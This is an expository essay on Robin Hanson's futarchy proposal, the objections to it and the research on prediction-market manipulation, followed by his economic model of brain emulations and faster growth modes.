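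Hanson's later post *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* describes alternatives to the legislature in this role. A country could make citizenships tradable and maximize the total market value of its citizenships and land. It could show random citizens pairs of possible outcomes and fit a formula to their choices. Or it could adopt the cryptographer Ralph Merkle's proposal that citizens rate their lives once a year on a scale from zero to one. Hanson kept the legislature as the most conservative option, because he prefers reforms that change one part of a system at a time. He also advised against frequent amendments, since traders would hold contracts on every past version until the last of them paid out.

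### How a policy becomes law

In symbols, a new policy N replaces the status quo Q when E[W|N] is clearly greater than E[W|Q]. W is the welfare measure, and E[W|N] is the value of W that traders expect if the country adopts N. The two numbers come from a pair of conditional markets, like those for keeping or dismissing a CEO, except that the contracts pay in proportion to W.

Hanson adds a check for mistakes in the welfare measure. In a second pair of markets, people bet on welfare as the law will define it later, perhaps in a year. A policy fails this check if the prices clearly imply that it would lower welfare under the later definition. Someone who spots a flaw in the measure can therefore bet that representatives will fix it. The prices are available at once, so a policy that passes becomes law immediately.

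As an example of cautious settings, Hanson suggests letting anyone bet, and letting anyone propose a policy for a $100,000 fee, which the government would pay back tenfold if the policy passed. The gap between the two prices would count as clear only if it were at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The bid-ask spread is the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and roughly indicates how vague a price is.

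The proposer would have to state a short period in which the policy can pass, what people must do to comply, what happens to those who don't, and which older laws it cancels. Courts would settle anything the text leaves ambiguous. They would also strike down policies that violate a bill of rights or that substantially change how the agencies define or measure welfare, and they could reject a welfare definition that was really a policy. Several agencies would collect the same data separately, so that corrupting one would not change the median. All existing laws would stay in force when the system began.

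### One bill, from proposal to settlement

Suppose a builders' association proposes a law that lets owners near railway stations put up apartment blocks. The country measures welfare as an average over the next twenty years, on a scale from zero to one. The association pays its $100,000 and names the first two weeks of March as the decision period. Traders use shares in a stock index fund as their money, which is one of Hanson's suggestions. A welfare contract pays the final score as a fraction of one index share, so a score of 0.56 pays 0.56 of a share.

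| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price if the bill passes | 0.523 | 0.525 |
| Average price if the bill fails | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Gap | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Twice the wider bid-ask spread | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The gap is large enough in both weeks. In the veto markets, which use next year's definition, the prices are 0.518 with the bill and 0.509 without it, so the bill becomes law and the association gets $1 million. If traders had expected representatives to start counting lost parkland, and had expected the bill to destroy a lot of it, the veto prices might have been 0.495 and 0.509, and the bill would have failed.

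During the second week Ruth bought 1,000 contracts from Omar in the market that assumes the bill passes, paying 525 index shares. The exchange now completes that trade and reverses every trade in the other market. If the agencies publish a score of 0.560, Omar owes Ruth 560 index shares and she gains 35. If the score is 0.500, she loses 25. She can sell her contracts at any time before then, and because both the stake and the payout are in index shares, she still earns the ordinary return on stocks while she waits.

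Ruth could be right about housing and still lose money, because a pandemic in year six would lower the final score whatever the bill did. Such a risk lowers both prices about equally, so it doesn't affect the government's comparison of them, but Ruth has to bear it. If the bill had failed, she would have got her 525 shares back and nobody would have learned whether she was right. In the paper, Hanson notes that someone who favors an unpopular policy therefore earns little by betting on it. He suggests trying such a policy on a small scale first, or betting on related questions to win a reputation for insight.

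### Companies and central banks first

Hanson wanted futarchy tested in laboratory experiments, then in companies, then in a government agency, before any country changed its constitution to adopt it.

Hanson's example is an imaginary company, OldTek, that uses markets to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. If, for 90 percent of the last week of a quarter, the best offer to buy shares in the dismissal market stayed above the best offer to sell in the market for keeping the CEO, OldTek's charter would require the directors to dismiss the CEO within the next quarter. Outsiders could trade anonymously, but the CEO and other insiders would have to trade under their own names, so that everyone could discount purchases the CEO made to save the job.

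He chose monetary policy for the agency trial because experts there largely agree on what a good result is and argue mostly about how to get it. The government would publish a formula covering the next forty quarters. A quarter's score might be its GDP growth minus unemployment, inflation and the size of any change in the policy settings. A quarter with 2.5 percent growth, 4.5 percent unemployment, 2 percent inflation and a quarter-point rise in interest rates would score −4.25. The contracts cannot pay less than zero, so the payout formula would have to shift such scores upward.

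Three markets would run each week, one for raising interest rates by one step, one for lowering them by one step and one for leaving them alone. If the price in the "up" or "down" market stayed above the price for no change all week, the central bank would move rates in that direction. It would also publish the economic data it now keeps to itself, for traders to use. Economists who thought the bank was making a mistake would have to convince traders.

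### The engineering method

The paper contains neither a formal model nor a statistical test of futarchy. Hanson says he is thinking as an engineer, not a scientist. A scientist, in his admitted caricature, won't recommend anything without solid evidence, and there can be no direct evidence about a form of government that nobody has tried. An engineer will work on an idea with a 5 percent chance of success if success would be worth thirty times the cost of trying. The expected return is then 1.5 times the cost. The engineer lists everything that might go wrong, looks for fixes, and builds a cheap prototype if the idea still seems promising.

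Most of the paper is a list of 33 objections with a short answer to each. Critics have pressed hardest on the several about rich traders, manipulation and values that are hard to measure, but some of the others do more to shape the design.

Most decisions are too small to measurably affect national welfare. If a new stadium would change the welfare score by 0.00001 and the gap between buy and sell offers is 0.002, market prices can't show whether the stadium would help. Hanson's solution is to use the national markets to approve rules for making smaller decisions. A rule might let a city build a stadium whenever prices in a local market indicate that it would raise regional welfare. Hanson later stressed in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that he wants one standard measure for nearly all big choices, and special measures only for decisions too small to affect it.

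Representatives might also smuggle policies into the welfare measure. If they want a certain road, they can add a term that is worth a great deal if the road is built and nothing otherwise, and traders will then have to approve it. Hanson would let courts reject such terms, as they reject tax laws aimed too directly at one person, and he hopes the public would treat them as a scandal. At worst, he says, the result would be something like ordinary democracy. That is a fair reply about a single road, but representatives could hide many policies in less obvious terms.

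Another objection is that every proposal takes up people's attention. Anyone whose interests a bill might threaten has to watch its market, and the prices don't reflect this burden because people have already borne it by then, whether the bill passes or fails. This is why Hanson would charge a fee for each proposal, though he doesn't claim to know the right amount. A country could begin with a fee of $10 million, and someone could then propose lowering it to $10,000. If traders expected the extra proposals to do more good than harm, the lower fee would become law.

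Military plans need secrecy, but market prices are public. Hanson would also let the markets approve a separate system for military decisions, perhaps one where only certain people could trade or see the prices. Ordinary traders could still overrule a military decision, and they would consider the harm of revealing the change to an enemy when pricing it.

The market can't account for the risk of extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet if everyone is dead. Traders would ignore that outcome, so a reckless policy could look better than it is. Hanson proposes that the agencies estimate afterward how much danger the country had faced and lower its welfare score accordingly. People would then be betting on an official opinion about disasters that did not happen, which is much easier to dispute than GDP.

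Under the heading "Correlation Is Not Causation", Hanson addresses decision selection bias. He recommends either having well-informed insiders trade or letting prices make the decision directly, with a short and definite decision period.

Many of the answers use one of two remedies. The first is to let the markets approve their own more detailed rules, which covers small decisions, secrecy, fees and the test for a clear price. The second is to add whatever was neglected to the welfare measure. Hanson does this for civil rights, extinction and the looks of cities, and he even says the country could give extra weight to powerful groups that might otherwise overthrow the government. Each fix sounds reasonable separately, but together they leave elected representatives with a very long and contentious formula to write. The paper gives no example of a finished formula.

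### What the paper leaves open

Hanson claims only that the idea deserves a test, and he describes the design as "not yet specific enough to officially propose". He doesn't claim that it would cure every failing of democracy, and he expects it to do nothing about governments' inability to bind their successors. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto on his university website, he writes that its policies could be anything from extreme socialism to a state with almost no functions, depending on what voters want and how traders think they can get it.

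Gelman noticed that Hanson had not settled which of two conflicting proposals would win. The 2007 text partly resolves this, since a newly approved policy overrides older laws that conflict with it. But that doesn't help when two conflicting bills are before the markets at once and each would raise welfare. Under a rule that compares each bill only with the status quo, the worse one could pass first. A later proposal could replace it, but by then the country might already have carried it out, for example by building a railway. The paper also barely covers emergencies or who would run the departments that carry out the laws.

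About 25 years after his 1999 article, Hanson returned to the gaps in his proposal. In *Futarchy Details*, he suggested auctioning a fixed number of proposal slots, perhaps one a week, and paying successful proposers about a third of the value the market put on their idea. A statistical test would determine whether a price difference was more than noise. He had also come to favor subsidizing traders, because rules that keep people from swaying policy for selfish reasons might drive away much of the trading.

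Hanson was still unsure how to handle redistribution. If an organization run by futarchy measures success by the total capital invested in it, which so far is $100, someone might offer to invest $1 more in exchange for 60 percent of the ownership. If the deal has no effect on later investment, the total rises to $101 and the markets approve it, even though the existing owners lose most of their stake. Traders might reject the offer for fear that such deals would scare off future investors, but Hanson was not confident that they would, or that a better measure would solve the problem. He thought early proposals might forbid certain kinds of redistribution later on, but a futarchy would then need a way to bind its future decisions, and he had not decided how it should do so.

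## The first objections to futarchy: values, manipulation and power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, introduced futarchy to its followers in a blog post for the Ethereum Foundation (2014). He referred readers to two long critiques, by Paul Hewitt and the blogger Mencius Moldbug. Hewitt doubted that anyone could forecast national welfare. Moldbug argued that traders with something to gain would buy the decisions they wanted. In 2005, Gelman had raised the more basic problem of what the welfare measure should contain.

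### Values that don't fit in a formula

Under futarchy, voters decide what they want before traders work out how to get it. Gelman compared futarchy to his idea of "institutional decision analysis", in which an organization uses formal rules because its members agree on their goals and have to justify their decisions carefully. He observed that futarchy would apply a formal rule to decisions that people now reach by bargaining, persuasion and maneuver. But people bargain partly because they disagree about goals. A country that can't agree on one housing bill may find it even harder to agree on how much homes, parks and quiet streets should count in every future bill.

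Some values also concern an act itself rather than its results. A voter may oppose the death penalty even if it improves every outcome the agencies measure. The legislature could respect that view by subtracting a large amount from the welfare score for each execution, but this would effectively settle the policy in advance, and Hanson wants courts to reject such terms. His safeguard against writing policies into the welfare measure would therefore exclude some sincere values too, unless the bill of rights already protected them.

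His plan for treaties, in which two countries would each count the other's citizens in their welfare measures, raises a similar difficulty. Whether foreigners matter is a question of values, but whether a treaty will benefit the country is a question of fact, which Hanson would normally leave to traders. Since only representatives can change the measure, they would have to predict the treaty's benefits themselves.

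The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed avoiding the formula by betting on which laws people will approve of in retrospect. A commenter on *Reply to Moldbug*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objected that many old laws are popular without being good.

People argue about taxes, roads or building rules largely in terms of their effects, so a rough measure may be good enough to choose between policies. The objection is strongest where people disagree about what is right, and futarchy would cover those questions too, because Hanson proposed it for government as a whole.

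### Gaming the welfare measure

Gelman asked why Hanson did not use a happiness survey instead of GDP, then saw the drawback himself. If the answers affect how people judge a government's policies, its opponents have a reason to say they are unhappy. Gelman's colleague Joe Bafumi had found such a pattern in how people describe their own finances. Hanson agreed that surveys could have this problem, and said he had suggested GDP only as a starting point.

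Harder statistics such as GDP have other weaknesses. GDP counts paid work but ignores most unpaid work. If two neighbors stop cleaning their own houses and each pays the other $100 a week to do it, GDP rises by $10,400 a year and neither house is any cleaner. A law that encouraged such swaps could win approval in the market, because traders make money by predicting GDP correctly, however people raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Representatives can close each loophole by adding terms to the measure, but for things like beauty or contentment they must rely on surveys and committees, which are easier to influence.

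Moldbug compared GDP to a company's gross revenue, since many bad decisions would increase Apple's sales. Hanson answered that a company should forecast its profits or stock price instead, and that a nation should use a full measure of welfare. His answer works better for a company than for a country, because investors already set a company's stock price, while a country's representatives would have to invent an equivalent.

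Bettors would have their own reason to tamper with the score. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short bets on the price of an asset. A trader holding such a bet can buy or sell the asset itself just before the bet settles to push the price to the side that pays. This takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative. In a futarchy, bets on every approved law would pay out on official welfare scores, so a small change in one score could be worth a great deal of money. Taking the median of several agencies' figures, as Hanson proposed, makes bribery harder, since someone would have to corrupt three agencies out of five, but it doesn't protect against tampering with tax records that all five use.

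### Traders who want to move the price

The journalist Matt Yglesias expected people to manipulate markets on climate change. He argued that coal and oil companies already spend heavily on misleading the public and might gladly lose money on bets if this weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* that such companies would make the prices more accurate.

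The bridge contract from the market scoring rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the true chance that the bridge opens on time is 50 percent, and the contractor wants it to look higher. He buys 50 shares for $28.09, which raises the price from 50 to about 62 cents. Those shares are worth $25 on average, so he expects to lose $3.09. An informed trader can then sell 50 shares to the market maker, which returns the price to 50 cents, and expects to make $3.09. The contractor's expected loss becomes the informed trader's expected profit each time this happens, which gives people a reason to study the construction schedule.

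Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, formalised this argument by adding a manipulator to Albert Kyle's standard model of trading. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target and minds more the further it strays. The other traders don't know the target, but they know roughly what to expect. If they expect him to push the price up by five cents on average, they allow for that, so his average target has no effect. If they become less certain about his target, they learn less from his orders, and people with real information can make more money by trading against him. More people then gather information, and the average accuracy of the price can rise.

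Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter published a laboratory test in 2006, in which they paid some traders to distort the price. These traders made biased offers, but the others compensated by changing the terms they would accept, and the prices remained accurate. In a second experiment, people outside the market estimated the value of the assets from the prices alone, and some traders had a stake in what those people concluded. These traders tried to mislead them, but the researchers found no evidence that the estimates got worse.

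Laboratory markets usually have students bet on abstract matters such as the number of balls in an urn. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on Manifold, a working site where people bet play money that they could turn into donations to charity. Hanson was among those who commented on their design. In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. This opened a gap of about ten points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

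Other traders only partly corrected the prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after sixty days. Markets with more traders undid 33 percent of the change in the first week, compared with 17 percent in markets with fewer. Prices also seemed to recover faster when another forecasting site, Metaculus, covered the same question, which suggests that traders without an outside estimate treat the price itself as evidence. A smaller follow-up, using a currency that people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

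Hanson had allowed for something like this in his reply to Yglesias. He accepted that a particular trade can move a price if others think the trader may know something, and claimed only that prices become more accurate on average when everyone knows that manipulators may be present. Rasooly and Rozzi measured the effect of individual trades, in markets where few people had any reason to expect interference. Their result therefore doesn't refute his theory, but it weakens the common view that other traders will quickly undo any manipulation. Markets with a median of a couple of dozen traders or fewer would be a poor basis for passing laws.

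*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one very rich bettor, or "whale", who overestimated one side's chances by ten points. The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market, or some 67 times the average bettor's budget, to cause a meaningful error. The well-informed bettors earned more when the whale was there, as Hanson's argument implies. Errors lasted longer when the other bettors were slow to change their minds or closely followed the market price.

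The same researchers derived a formula for the lasting error when bettors don't copy the price. The error is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the size of its mistake, so a whale with 40 percent of the money and a ten-point mistake moves the price by four points. That may not matter much in an election forecast, but a futarchy has to compare prices that are very close together. In the example of the housing bill near railway stations, the deciding gap in the second week was 0.014. By this formula, a trader with 14 percent of the money who acted as if the price were 0.1 too low could create a gap of that size. A trader who acted as if it were 0.4 too low would need only 3.5 percent. However, the simulation fixes the number of bettors, so it can't show how many informed traders a rich manipulator would attract.

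Smart and colleagues also point out that much of the evidence that market prices are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each trader to small stakes, such as the Iowa Electronic Markets. Hanson relied on the Iowa results in his case for futarchy, but they can't show whether prices would stay accurate against someone with millions to spend.

Manipulation may do harm even when it fails. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had people act as managers who could see market prices. When there were manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. When they merely suspected manipulation, they chose worse policies even when there was none. This is a serious problem for advisory markets, which Hanson would introduce first. Under full futarchy no manager could ignore the price, but citizens might not obey a law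 if they suspected that someone had manipulated the market to get it passed.

### The debate with Mencius Moldbug

Mencius Moldbug was the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who believes that aristocratic and monarchical governments worked better than democratic ones. Hanson debated him on January 16, 2010, during the weekend of a Foresight Institute technology conference. Moldbug (2010) reconstructed his own argument from memory soon afterward in *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*.

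He asked the audience to imagine spectators betting on a game of chess. Before each of White's turns, they bet on White's chances of winning with each possible move. White plays the move with the best odds, and the exchange cancels the bets on the other moves. Moldbug accepted that this could produce good chess if the bettors included people who knew chess and had more money behind them than the fools, and if the bettors had no stake in which move White played.

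Moldbug thought government failed on both counts. To explain the second, he compared the X dollars a trader would gain if the government made a certain decision with the Y dollars the trader would expect to lose by betting enough to bring it about. If X is greater than Y, manipulation is profitable. Nobody can measure either number for a national policy, so nobody can promise that Y will always be larger. Moldbug argued that Hanson's theory and experiments covered only cases in which it was. When an audience member asked for a real example where X would be larger, Moldbug hesitated and then suggested limits on carbon emissions, where the sums at stake are enormous and no one has experience of such deep cuts.

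Moldbug said that the informed traders in Hanson's model had unlimited funds and knew the size of the manipulation. He was wrong about the manipulation, since the model assumes that traders are uncertain about the manipulator's target. He was closer to right about funds. An early version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, so only the price limits how much they bet. Real traders with a small advantage on an uncertain question will limit their stakes.

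A reader of Overcoming Bias raised a similar worry about California. If a market decided whether the state raised taxes or cut public salaries, the groups affected would have far more at stake than the traders. Hanson apparently replied that speculators together have much more money than the state employees' union. That is true, but speculators can also invest in thousands of other places, and will bring their money to this market only if they are fairly sure the price is wrong.

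A few weeks later, in February, Moldbug (2010) claimed in *PIPE shorting and Professor Hanson’s head* to have found a real decision market that people manipulated. In some private share deals, a struggling company receives, say, $20 million now and repays it in new shares at whatever the stock price is on June 1. At $10 a share the investor gets two million shares, but at $2 the investor gets ten million, which is half of a company that began with ten million. So the investor gains by driving the price down. One way is to sell borrowed shares and later repay the loan with the new shares instead of buying shares on the open market. Moldbug cited enforcement cases over alleged trading of this kind, but admitted the evidence was not conclusive.

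The example is a poor match for an ordinary prediction market, where a manipulator normally holds losing bets until they are settled. But conditional contracts offer a similar escape, because the exchange cancels them when the condition isn't met. Suppose a landlords' association wants to stop the railway housing bill. It sells the contracts that count only if the bill passes, until their price no longer exceeds the price of those that count only if it fails. If the price stays down for two weeks, the bill fails, the exchange reverses the sales, and the association gets its money back. A group could force through a bad bill in the same way, by selling the contracts that count only if the bill fails.

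Traders who think the association is wrong can buy the underpriced contracts. They risk little because they get their money back if the bill fails, but they profit only if enough others join them to save it. If the bill passes, the association's bets stand and it can expect to lose money. The expected loss that is supposed to deter manipulation therefore falls only on manipulators who fail, so it deters less than in the ordinary prediction market that Hanson and Oprea modeled.

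Refunds can give even a trader who doesn't care about the decision a reason to distort it. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 if the board keeps the CEO and $95 if it dismisses him, but other traders think they would be worth only $90 after a dismissal. A trader who knows better buys shares at $90 in the dismissal market. If the board keeps the CEO, the exchange cancels her purchase and she earns nothing. But if she can sell enough shares in the other market to push the price there below $90, and nobody corrects it, the board will dismiss him. Her sales are then void, and she gains $5 on each share she bought, while the other shareholders lose $5 a share.

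Hanson answered Moldbug by proposing to start with markets on dismissing CEOs and give them more authority only as they built up a good record. On his blog, he complained that Moldbug would accept no evidence from a laboratory or from any organization smaller than a nation. He also noted that Moldbug simply assumed his own preferred rulers would never take bribes. On the Bayesian Investor blog, an attendee of the conference summed up Moldbug's case as the objection that futarchy has no guarantee against manipulation.

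No form of government offers that guarantee, so it is unreasonable to demand one. A trial in companies would also show how often manipulators succeed when the stakes are modest. It would show less about decisions on war, where Moldbug has the better argument. He imagined Hitler betting all of Germany's central bank reserves on a market that decided whether America should surrender. Hanson's separate system for military decisions might keep such a bettor out, but the people who decided who could trade would then hold much of the power.

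### Who keeps the score

Moldbug proposed finding a real statesman instead of building new political machinery, much as someone who wants good chess hires a chess player. Futarchy would need powerful officials anyway. Some would certify the welfare score, others would decide whether a proposal had met the threshold, and judges would decide whether a term in the measure was really a policy. A faction that controlled these posts could control the laws without betting.

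Control of the statistics would be especially valuable, because traders estimate the number that the agencies will publish. If traders expect a politically controlled statistics office to exaggerate incomes in the ruling party's districts, laws that send money to those districts will look better than they are, and honest traders will approve them long before the office publishes a false figure.

Hanson deliberately left the measure of welfare to elected representatives, as he stresses in *Merkle's Futarchy* on Overcoming Bias, so voters could still remove representatives who tolerated false statistics. Futarchy depends on honest courts no more than democracies do. But it depends more on honest statistics, because today a voter who distrusts the official figures can still judge a government by her own experience.

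Money would also affect which proposals were considered. Gelman thought a $100,000 fee would shut many people out, though he conceded that money already helps politicians win votes. The economist Eric Crampton, writing on the blog Offsetting Behaviour (2010), found it hard to imagine that listing a policy would ever cost more than getting a parliament to consider it. One of Gelman's readers suggested collecting signatures instead. This would suit a group with many supporters and little money, and it is compatible with the rest of Hanson's design.

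Wealth also affects the betting itself, since people with more money can move prices further. Someone living on public assistance may know better than any investor how a change in its rules would work out, but can't bet much on it. Investors could profit by asking such people, and some probably would if the sums were large enough.

### Distant payoffs and small effects

Before the debate, Chris Masse of Midas Oracle taunted Hanson for taking on Moldbug instead of Hewitt. Hanson then asked Hewitt to name his three most important claims and answered them.

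Hewitt's main argument was that individual traders' mistakes cancel out only when they are small compared with what the traders know. On a policy against global warming, he expected the market to average a lot of guesses. Hanson replied that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look but never become worthless, and that governments don't need any fixed level of accuracy. Legislatures also have to guess at distant effects, and their members have little incentive to try hard, so a market needs only to do better than they do. That is the right standard, but as Hanson acknowledged, the markets' successes so far came over fairly short periods. Those successes are a reason to test markets on longer-term questions, but they don't show that markets would do better than legislatures.

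Moldbug doubted that a market could detect one policy's effect on GDP when nobody could forecast GDP to within the size of that effect. He compared the attempt to picking up signals from another star on a portable radio. Hanson replied that people judge the effects of choices on outcomes they can't predict all the time. For example, nobody can predict the date of their own death, but they can reasonably expect to live longer if they exercise. Crampton said he could bet that a minimum wage of $50 an hour would lower GDP in twenty years without knowing what GDP would be.

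Both replies rely on effects that are large or well studied. Suppose a trader correctly believes that an obscure bill would raise the welfare score by 0.001, while pandemics, wars and inventions typically move the score by 0.1 either way. If she buys 1,000 contracts, she expects to gain one index share, but she could easily end up 100 ahead or behind. She could sell as soon as the bill passed, but then her profit would depend on whether other traders came to agree with her.

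It can also be hard to tell when traders know nothing. Moldbug's example was a market on the length of an unseen emperor's nose, which would produce a price that looked just like an informed one. Hanson suggested having traders bet on the whole range of possible answers, so that a wide distribution would reveal their ignorance. Under his rule for passing laws, the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell is a simpler warning sign. But the market scoring rule, his solution to thin trading, quotes almost the same price to buyers and sellers of a single contract however little anyone knows, so using it would remove that warning.

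Hewitt also objected that no country could afford every policy that improved on the status quo. Hanson answered that a policy threatening the nation's finances would threaten its welfare, and traders would allow for that. This is a good answer for one expensive bill, but when many individually affordable bills compete for the same money, futarchy must also determine which to pass together. In his reply to Gelman, Hanson mentioned that traders could bet on combinations. But even a few dozen bills have far too many combinations for people to study one by one, so a computer would have to set most of the prices using assumptions about how the bills affect one another.

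## 1994 to 2016: the em scenario from first essay to The Age of Em

Hanson's second major idea dates from his first year as a doctoral student. In Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, a podcast interview, he recalled going home for Christmas in 1993 and applying the basic economics he had just learned to a world where people could copy minds onto computers. He published the result the next year in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine, and then mostly left the subject alone for two decades.

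*If Uploads Come First* (1994) explores what would follow if engineers could copy human brains into computers before they could build human-level AI any other way. After nine years of AI research, Hanson suspected that designing an intelligent program from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever attempted, though he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain would exist before anyone knew how to program them to think, and copying a brain would be the quickest way to get human-level software. Whether emulation would come first is a separate dispute from what would follow if it did. Hanson called the copies "uploads" in the essay and "ems" only later.

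### How copying lowers pay

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. She doesn't feel strongly about whether there are more people like her, but somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with her skills and memories and would have to find her own job. Hanson thought the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for her own hardware and repay it from her wages.

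Suppose firms pay a contract lawyer $100,000 a year, and an equally good em costs $10,000 a year in hardware, energy, space and repairs. At that wage, a new copy has $90,000 left each year after covering her costs. Lenders will lend her the money for hardware in return for part of that surplus, and they will do the same for later copies. But firms have only so much work for lawyers at $100,000, so each new batch has to accept less. At $60,000, a copy still has $50,000 left each year, so the copying continues. It stops when the wage is close to $10,000, because another copy would no longer earn enough to cover her costs.

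If the cost of running an em halves every two years, as computer prices roughly did in the 1990s, it falls from $10,000 to $5,000 after two years, $2,500 after four and $1,250 after six. After each fall, new copies can undercut the existing ones and still cover their costs, so the wage falls too. After six years, a job that once paid $100,000 pays about $1,250, which covers everything an em needs but is too little for a human lawyer to live on.

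The wage in this example is a subsistence wage, which covers only the cost of keeping the worker going. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages sink to that level. Humans have escaped this for two centuries because output has grown faster than people could or would have children. An em population could grow as fast as factories made computers, and each new em would already be a trained adult.

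Most ems could refuse to take part without changing the result. If one able lawyer is willing and nobody stops her, her copies can take all the contract work. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be too many willing ems for them to agree to keep wages up. He again assumes that ems have not organized to avoid competing in a passage from his later book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). A union of copies of the same person might hold together better than a human one, so this condition is more serious than it looks.

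The $1,250 figure also depends on the whole cost falling, not just the price of computers. Hanson later estimated that ems using the most efficient hardware would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware. If half of the original $10,000 went to power and cooling and never fell, the em would still cost $5,625 a year after six years. Hanson also expects some gap between wages and costs. By the time 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. If that cost is $1,250, the wage could be as high as about $5,000.

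### Which ems would multiply

Falling wages would also change what the typical worker was like. Few people today would accept a life of hard work at subsistence pay, and if ems all shared ordinary tastes, most would stop making copies well before wages fell that far. But the few who wanted to go on would multiply, and their copies would have exactly the same attitudes. Investors would speed this up by looking for able people who valued life even when it was hard, since they would be the best credit risks.

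Hanson concluded that the ems who came to dominate would be those whose choices brought their line of copies the highest long-run return, not that ems would become as poor as possible. An em who copied herself wildly, just because she liked company, would soon have many poor copies and little money to make more, while one who never copied herself would own a shrinking share of the world. The dominant ems would spend money on leisure when it made them more productive and skip most other comforts.

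Attitudes to death would shift the same way. Suppose a copy could attempt a risky project that would probably fail and leave her unable to pay for the hardware she runs on. She will decline if she regards the end of a copy as death, but accept if she regards it as losing a day's memories, like a drunk who forgets a party. Over many such gambles, the copies of those who accept will come to outnumber the others.

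### A model of output and wages

In 1998 Hanson put the wage argument into a standard model of economic growth. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from an equation for the total output of an economy:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is every other kind of capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much output depends on each input. Hanson's only change is to define L as the sum of human workers and machines smart enough to replace them.

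While such machines cost too much to be worth building, labor grows only as fast as the human population, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors choose between ordinary computers and artificial workers according to which pays better, until both pay the same. The wage then equals the rent on a computer:

wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

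If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, a $25,000 computer rents for about $9,900 a year, most of which covers the machine's loss of value. Six years later, an equivalent computer costs $3,125 and rents for about $1,240. The wage falls as fast as the price, which is why the lawyer ended up with $1,250.

The same model gives a growth rate for the whole economy. Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and the human population growing by 1.5 percent. Without artificial workers, output grows at

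(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year,

which doubles it every 16 years. With them, labor becomes one more thing that gets cheaper as computers do, so its exponent of 0.25 is added to the 0.02 for computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months, but income per worker falls sharply because the number of workers grows even faster. If some rich people insist on being served by real humans, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months.

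The result depends heavily on computer prices continuing to halve at a fixed rate, whatever else happens in the economy. Hanson also assumed that factories could produce any amount of hardware immediately. Economists who have since studied full automation agree with him more about growth than about wages. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise the growth rate dramatically, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are and which technologies improve. Hanson reaches a stronger conclusion about wages because he also assumes that workers can be manufactured without limit and will accept any wage that covers their costs.

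### The growth-mode argument

Hanson defended the seemingly absurd idea that the world economy could go from growing 3 or 4 percent a year to doubling every 18 months by arguing that growth had sped up by much more than that before.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he used estimates of world output that run from the present back to two million B.C. The economic historian Brad De Long had built most of the series from population figures, since average consumption hardly changed for most of history. Hanson described it as the sum of several economies, each doubling at its own steady rate:

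W(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is the doubling time of one economy, and each c sets that economy's starting size. A fast-growing economy can remain too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the old one within a few doublings. A growth mode is a long period in which one economy dominates.

Hanson preferred a variant in which two modes, x and y, combine as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the changeover sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and workers, and 0.094 for the much smoother change from farming to industry.

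| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred variant |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | between 0.05 and 4 years | between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks |

The plain sum also needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is an estimate of the rate that growth is approaching, because in the preferred variant the world economy is still partway through its slow change from farming to industry.

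Hanson based his forecast for the next growth mode on how much faster each past mode was than the one before. He started with animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Foraging grew about 150 times as fast as that, farming about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy will double every one to two weeks or so.

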